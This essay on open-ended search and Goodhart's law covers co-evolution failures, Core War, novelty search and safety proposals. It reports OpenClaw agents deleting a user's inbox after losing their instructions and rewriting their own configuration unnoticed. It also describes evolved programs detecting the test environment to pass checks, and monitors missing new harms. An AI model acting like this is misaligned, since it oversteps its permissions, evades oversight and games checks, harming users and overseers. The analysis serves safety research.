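The scoring rule helps explain why evolving the formulas made so little difference. Neither term can be negative, so a formula with both a and b close to 1 gives every robot nearly the highest score any formula could give it, and the other formulas hardly matter. Novelty also tends to outweigh closeness. If a robot stops 20 cells from the goal and an average of 5 cells from its nearest neighbours, it gets at most 0.05 for closeness but up to 5 for novelty. So SAFE was probably close to ordinary novelty search. Sipper and colleagues present the experiment as preliminary, and it gives little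 evidence that evolving the evaluator helped.

### How co-evolution fails

A co-evolving evaluator has more influence if the artifacts affect which evaluators survive. Imagine a population of programs that sort lists of numbers and a population of test lists. A program scores by sorting lists correctly, and a list scores by defeating programs. As the programs improve, the lists should become harder. Four things commonly go wrong:

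- **Cycling.** Lists with repeated numbers spread, and the programs learn to handle them but get worse at long lists. Long lists then spread, the programs adapt again, and the repeated numbers return. Both populations keep changing without getting better overall.
- **Disengagement.** The lists become so hard that every program fails all of them. All programs then have the same score, and selection can't tell which are better. The same happens if the programs beat every list.
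- **Forgetting.** Every program can sort short lists, so short lists earn nothing and die out. Later programs may lose the ability to sort them, and no remaining test would reveal the loss.
- **Collusion.** If lists gain by being sorted correctly, both populations do best with lists of one number. Programs and tests then agree perfectly, and the programs are useless.

A hall of fame, a common remedy for cycling and forgetting, stores successful opponents or tests from earlier rounds so that new candidates face them too. This takes more computation as the collection grows, so a designer may use only a sample of it. To prevent disengagement, the designer can reward tests that some programs pass and others fail, much as the learnability score p(1 − p) is higher for tasks with mixed results. Giving the two populations opposing objectives discourages collusion but encourages impossible tests,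 so it works best together with a reward for mixed results. A hall of fame can't contain tests that nobody has produced yet. For example, after KataGo's developers added known attacks to its training, new versions of those attacks still worked.

### Core War and its hall of fame

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a hall of fame in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a circular memory, usually of 8,000 cells, and try to make each other crash. A warrior can overwrite an opponent's instructions, copy itself or scan the memory for enemies.

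Digital Red Queen starts with one warrior. In each round, it uses MAP-Elites to evolve a new warrior that can beat the previous winners, with a language model writing the mutations. The archive's descriptor records how many parallel threads a warrior starts and how much memory it uses. The round's best warrior joins the set of opponents, and earlier winners never change.

The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, because each had specialized in its own training opponent. The researchers then ran 96 multi-round searches from different starting warriors. The winners' average performance against 317 human-written warriors not used in selection rose over the rounds. The number of rock-paper-scissors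 loops among the winners fell by 77% when new warriors had to face ten past winners instead of one.

Testing against human-written warriors makes this evidence of real progress, because a rising win rate against only the search's own past winners could have come from learning their particular weaknesses, as it partly did for KataGo. But the human warriors are a fixed sample of strategies that people have thought of, so results against them don't show how an evolved warrior would do against an attack designed for it.

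The search also became less open-ended. Warriors from separate runs performed more and more alike against the human opponents, though their code remained varied, and their behaviour changed less with each round. Part of this slowdown comes from the hall of fame, because adding a winner to a battle that already has ten changes the conditions much less than adding one did in the second round. As the hall of fame grows, the evaluator becomes steadier and the shift slows, which makes a proxy easier to check but continued novelty harder to sustain.

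In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) got more variety by running the search on four different language models that exchanged winners. With the same total number of model calls, the combined archive filled 80.6% of its cells, compared with 63.0% for a single model and 59.0% for four copies of the same model. The best warriors also did better on average against human-written ones, but for most models the gain was small compared with the variation between runs.

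Kumar and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict, from a warrior's code, how well it would do against human-written warriors. The model explained about 46% of the variation in performance. They suggest that better predictors could one day replace some of the battles. That would save computation, but a predictor trained on past warriors would need revalidation as new kinds appeared.

### The need for an outside source of truth

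A critic can object that letting the evaluator evolve never connects it to what the designer wants. If no part of a search, including its starting point, contains any information about what she wants, the search would produce the same tests, scores and artifacts whatever she wanted, so the results could suit her only by luck.

The objection is correct, but it applies to fewer systems than it may seem to. Information about the target can enter before the search begins, as knowledge of physics or a language model's training data. R-Zero's Solver could improve for a while without outside answers, presumably because the base model already contained a lot of mathematical knowledge. The falling accuracy of its labels suggests that this knowledge covered the new questions less and less well. A system can also find some errors by checking for contradictions. If two evaluators disagree about whether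 a proof is valid, at least one is wrong, but this check misses errors they share.

The systems in this section all have an outside source of truth, though some sources are much closer to the real target than others:

| System | What adapts during the search | Outside source of truth |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL | Model of drag and lift | Flow simulator |
| Autofocusing | Weights on old measurements | The original laboratory measurements |
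| Iterated RLHF, as simulated | Reward model | A larger, fixed reward model |
| Evolving penalties | List of penalties | Psychologists' earlier preferences and a language model's opinion of bad habits |
| SAFE | Weights on closeness and novelty | The position of the goal |
| Digital Red Queen | Set of opponents | The rules of Core War, with human-written warriors to measure progress |

SAFE and Digital Red Queen have the most dependable sources of feedback, because a program can check whether a robot reached the goal or a warrior survived, but neither involves human preferences. The simulated RLHF experiments do, but they define the larger model's judgments as correct on every response, however strange. They therefore test whether a reward model can keep up with a reliable judge, but not what happens when the judge also becomes unreliable.

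### When people can't judge the artifacts

Experts already have trouble judging some of today's artifacts. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly with one another when rating language models' responses, even with a shared scoring guide.

Revalidation takes more checks when human verdicts are unreliable. Suppose a proxy accepts or rejects each artifact, and a person's verdict on the same artifact is correct with probability r. The person's random errors multiply the measured difference between a good proxy and a bad one by 2r − 1. The number of checks needed for the same precision therefore grows roughly as 1/(2r − 1)², and no number is enough if r is 0.5, because the person is guessing. If r is 0.9, revalidation needs at least 1.6 times as many checks as with perfect verdicts. If r is 0.55, it needs at least 100 times as many, so the schedule with the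 fewest checks goes from 165 to 16,500 or more.

Even this assumes that the errors are random and that the designer knows r. If a search has found artifacts that most people misjudge in the same way, extra verdicts will only make her more confident in the wrong answer. Retraining the proxy on those verdicts would teach it to make the same mistake.

People can sometimes judge what an artifact does when they can't judge the artifact itself. A passenger who doesn't understand an aircraft's design can still see whether it flies. This works best when the consequences appear quickly and are easy to recognize. A counsellor's reply may take months to help or harm a patient. By then, a search that needs fresh checks every seven generations could have moved far beyond the replies whose effects people can now measure.

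## Control, creativity and searching without an objective

Keeping a proxy accurate during a long search requires repeated checks, which people may eventually be unable to carry out. A designer could instead stop using the proxy to guide the search. Goodhart's law concerns measures that are being optimized, and novelty search doesn't optimize any measure of progress towards a goal, so it might seem to escape the law altogether.

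Lehman and Stanley originally argued that novelty search is immune to deception because it ignores the objective. *Review Essay*, a blog review of their later book, quotes Goodhart's law as a problem with objectives and presents novelty as their solution. But deception and Goodhart's law are different problems, because a deceptive score may still identify success perfectly, as distance from the exit does in a maze.

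### Breeding without a proxy

Suppose a robot's simulated speed is its true speed plus an error, true speed and error vary equally across robots, and offspring inherit both. In the breeding example at the start, ten rounds of selecting the better half of 100 candidates raised the average score by about 8 standard deviations. With the same selection on simulated speed, about 4 of those 8 would be error. If the designer selects for novelty instead, and novelty is unrelated to the error, the average error stays at zero, because a robot whose speed the simulator overestimates is no more likely to have offspring than any other.

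This is correct as a claim about breeding. Lehman and Stanley would add that the designer gives up little, because searching for an ambitious objective seldom leads to it. Picbreeder's users often failed when they tried to evolve a particular kind of image, yet they found many such images while looking for something else. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley set some of the published images as objectives, and the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again.

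Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, also tested whether novelty search's advantage was limited to mazes designed to be deceptive. They generated 360 mazes at random and ran each search method ten times per maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than a search that rewarded closeness to the goal, but no method reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route exceeded 80 steps. They suggest that a search may be able either to reach a specific, fairly modest objective or to discover many interesting things that nobody anticipated or necessarily wanted. On that view, giving up the objective also means giving up much of the control over what the search produces.

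### Where the pressure comes back

One reply is that novelty is itself a score, which novelty search maximizes. Lehman and Stanley answer that an objective describes a region the search should move towards, whereas novelty favours no region and changes constantly. That is a good reason not to call novelty an objective, but Goodhart's law applies to any measure used for selection. Novelty is a proxy for stepping stones, and a candidate can score highly by being different in a useless way.

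The reply is weak in a walled maze, where the archive soon covers the differences that are easy to produce, but much stronger on an open plain or in a simulator with a fault that throws robots to unpredictable places.

Another reply is that somebody has to choose among the products of novelty search. Suppose it produces 1,000 robots whose scores are spread like those of the first batch above, and the designer picks the one with the highest simulated speed. Its score will be about 3.2, of which about 1.6 is error. Choosing at the end therefore brings back one round of selection on the proxy, compared with ten in breeding. (The robots bred for speed would also be truly faster, with a true speed of about 4 against 1.6, because random error of this kind weakens selection without reversing it.) If she then uses the chosen robots to start a new search, the rounds add up again. They would also add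 up if she followed Lehman and Stanley's suggestion of optimizing novelty search's most promising finds with an objective function.

Even a search that ends at the first success needs a way to recognize it. *A Review of “Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned”*, on the blog of the software company Atomic Object, objects that a person still has to notice that leaving the maze was the valuable part. Recognizing success is easy in a maze, because a program can check the robot's position exactly, but it is harder with a learned judge. If the judge wrongly passes one bad candidate in 10,000, a search that tries 250,000 candidates will produce about 25 false successes. If only one candidate is a real success, the first to pass has about a 4% chance of being the real one, even though the search does not favour candidates that fool the judge.

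The most serious reply on safety is that novelty search will probably reach the blind spots in a safety check, even though it isn't drawn to them, because it tries nearly every kind of behaviour. If a check fails on 1% of all kinds of behaviour, a search that visits 10 kinds at random has about a 10% chance of meeting a blind spot, and a search that visits 300 has about a 95% chance. An ordinary optimizer that visits 10 kinds may have a higher chance than 10% if unsafe behaviour happens to score well, because it will then be drawn to the blind spots.

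How much this matters depends on what happens to the candidates. If they all stay in a simulator and engineers thoroughly examine the one they intend to build, the other 299 kinds do no harm. If the search runs on a real robot or a live computer network, trying a candidate can cause damage. A system that releases everything it makes can also cause damage.

### Three levels of incentive

The designer of a search without an objective still wants something from it. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the designer's ideal objective, which usually includes not causing harm, from the explicit incentives that drive the search. They add a third level, agent incentives, which are the drives of the agents that the search produces, if those agents can learn and pursue goals. Removing the objective from the search changes only the explicit incentives.

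Ecoffet and colleagues call the explicit incentive of an open-ended search a "speculative hypothesis" about which creative forces will meet the ideal objective. A designer who rewards survival and reproduction in the hope of getting intelligence is betting that intelligence will help organisms survive, though they can survive in countless other ways. The paper compares this designer to an economic regulator, who sets rules for other people's inventions without specifying what they invent.

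Testing the hypothesis requires running the search, perhaps many times. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a fixed period, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. If the copies end in very different places, one good outcome is weak evidence about the next run. They also propose training a controller to choose the explicit incentives, given an ideal objective that the experimenters have specified exactly. This would show how far incentives can steer a search when the objective is already specified, though it would not help a designer specify one.

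Agent incentives are proxies too. Hunger led our ancestors to eat when food was scarce, and natural selection in effect validated it under those conditions. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Nobody wrote hunger into an objective function, but it has failed as a written proxy does when conditions change.

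### Evolution as a case study

To compare the levels, Ecoffet and colleagues treat biological evolution as if its ideal objective had been beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive, surviving and reproducing, seems unrelated to that objective, but it produced human beings. Human desires then diverged from the incentive. For example, sexual desire once led fairly reliably to children, but with birth control it no longer does.

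This divergence would be a failure by the standards of most AI safety work, which aims to make an agent pursue what its designers specified. Ecoffet and colleagues think it may be desirable. Reason first helped people survive, but they could also use it to question their desires and build institutions for other ends. If a society devoted itself entirely to maximizing reproduction, they argue, it would eliminate love, justice and intellectual life as inefficient. They conclude that nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans departed from evolution's incentive.

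However, the people who approve of this departure hold the values that came out of it. The designer of an artificial search is in evolution's place, and if agents depart from her incentives, this could lead to things she would find worthless or dangerous. She also cannot count on agents to depart from a bad incentive. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Ecoffet and colleagues discuss, an extremely capable agent can pursue a trivial goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, even if it understands that the goal is trivial.

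Ecoffet and colleagues accept that safety may depend on whether the agents would have values like ours or respect our moral worth. They recommend studying how human morality evolved and how likely that outcome was. They add that agents might be more likely to reach the same moral judgments if moral realism is correct, meaning that some ethical claims are objectively true.

Attempts to control nature have had mixed results. People bred friendly dogs from wolves, and foxes became tame in only 30 generations of selective breeding. In both cases, the breeders could see the trait they wanted and select for it directly. By contrast, the cane toads people released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and caused ecological havoc.

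### Surprises from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and many other researchers, collects first-hand accounts of surprising results in computer experiments. In one experiment, a researcher rewarded simulated creatures for moving quickly, expecting them to walk or crawl. Some evolved to be tall and fall over, which moved them fast enough to score well. Rewarding speed was a poor way to specify what the researcher wanted.

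Another account involves programs that copied themselves inside a computer, with no goal beyond reproduction. The researcher wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to respond to conditions found only in the test environment by copying more slowly. This bears directly on the claim about Goodhart's law, because selection by the test produced programs that passed it without having the property it was meant to ensure, even though the search had no objective function.

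Surprises can also be welcome. Researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a six-legged robot to walk, with the archive sorted by how much each foot touched the ground. They expected the cell for no foot contact to stay empty, but the search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Researchers chose these stories because they were remarkable, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such things happen. It does suggest why control is difficult. The falling creatures and the elbow-walking robot both met their criteria as written in ways nobody had foreseen, and only a person who knew what each experiment was for could tell which was a failure.

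### What safety measures would cost

Two position papers propose ways to keep open-ended systems safe. Hughes and colleagues call their safety requirements minimum specifications for any open-ended system worth building. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety work must come before deployment and offers a longer list of measures. Both papers propose research directions, so most of the evidence has to come from other work.

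Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent for which users write add-on skills. It reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days, and its registry grew to more than 5,400 skills, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Growth outpaced security work in this case, but that doesn't show the conflict is unavoidable. A faster proof checker, for instance, would speed up a search for theorems without accepting more false proofs or restricting which theorems the search tries.

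**Limits on the search.** Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviours known to be safe. If the set of safe behaviours is fixed, this bounds the shift, and old checks keep much of their value. It also sacrifices the most novelty, since it excludes everything further away. If the designer adds each newly checked behaviour to the set, the permitted region moves, so the method follows the shift rather than bounding it and requires continual checking. Sheth and colleagues also propose a budget for how much successive artifacts may differ. This limits how fast the shift happens but not how far it goes, because a search limited to 0.1 standard deviations per generation can still move 10 standard deviations in 100 generations.

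Both papers borrow such limits from safe exploration in reinforcement learning, where the task is usually fixed. The cloth-folding experiment described earlier tested one such limit, a penalty on unfamiliar states. The penalty helped, but the task did not require novelty. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a more relevant test, in which a search must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall. Comparing the result with an unrestricted search would measure how much the limit reduces novelty. But avoiding a crash without trying the behaviour requires a prediction, and the predictor is another proxy checked on earlier cases.

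Sheth and colleagues recommend rules of conduct that a system must never violate, which would restrict novelty only where the rules apply. Such rules can fail if they are kept only in an agent's working memory. In an incident they describe, an OpenClaw agent had instructions to ask before acting on a user's email, but lost them when the software compressed its working memory, and it began deleting the inbox. A separate program that blocked deletion without confirmation would not have depended on the agent's memory.

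**Steering.** Hughes and colleagues would like people to guide a search towards useful artifacts, and the system to alert them to unexpected and important ones. They describe directing a system effectively towards any objective while keeping it open-ended as an open problem. A possible reason follows from Lehman and Stanley's argument: a person who steers towards an ambitious goal may reject the stepping stones that lead there, just as an objective function would. Steering also changes the direction of the shift without necessarily limiting its size.

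Steering away from danger needs less foresight, because people only have to recognize what they don't want. It still reduces novelty somewhat, since a rejected artifact may have been a step towards something harmless and valuable. The experiment described earlier, in which people guided novelty search, measured only the search's efficiency. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest similar studies to find out whether human choices also make the products safer.

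**Informed oversight.** Oversight by itself only detects problems. Hughes and colleagues stress that people must understand at least part of what an artifact means before they can judge it, and therefore favour automated interpretation and systems designed to teach their observers. If people reject everything they don't understand, oversight also limits the search by removing the artifacts that go beyond human knowledge.

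Because people can't examine everything, Sheth and colleagues suggest that a lightweight monitor screen all artifacts and pass suspicious ones to more capable reviewers. Suppose a search makes 10,000 artifacts a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor flags 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the rest. Reviewers receive about 209 artifacts, including 9 or 10 harmful ones. If the search moves on to new kinds of artifacts and the monitor catches only half of the harmful ones, reviewers receive about 205, including 5 harmful ones. Their workload has hardly changed, and the system looks safer because they find fewer harmful artifacts. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged artifacts could reveal the problem, but a sample of 1,000 would include a harmful artifact only about 40% of the time.

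**Continuing evaluation.** Sheth and colleagues want benchmarks that change with the system. They also want red teams, who deliberately try to provoke failures, to test the whole process instead of a single frozen model. Such evaluation can keep up with the shift if designers use the results to update their checks. Otherwise it only detects the shift. Measuring doesn't reduce novelty, although waiting for results slows the search. The experiments on retrained reward models give this approach some support, but they tested whether an evaluator kept up with preferences, not whether it caught dangerous behaviour. Sheth and colleagues also suggest overseers that evolve with the system, but these could suffer from the disengagement and collusion described in the previous section.

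Evaluation also has to be frequent enough to catch problems in time. In another incident they cite, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Hughes and colleagues expect some failures to be impossible to predict, and want systems whose safety improves in response to them. There is still time to respond after two weeks of altered instructions, but there may be none once the design of a dangerous pathogen has been released. A search that could produce such a design therefore needs a limit before it starts, even if the limit greatly reduces novelty.
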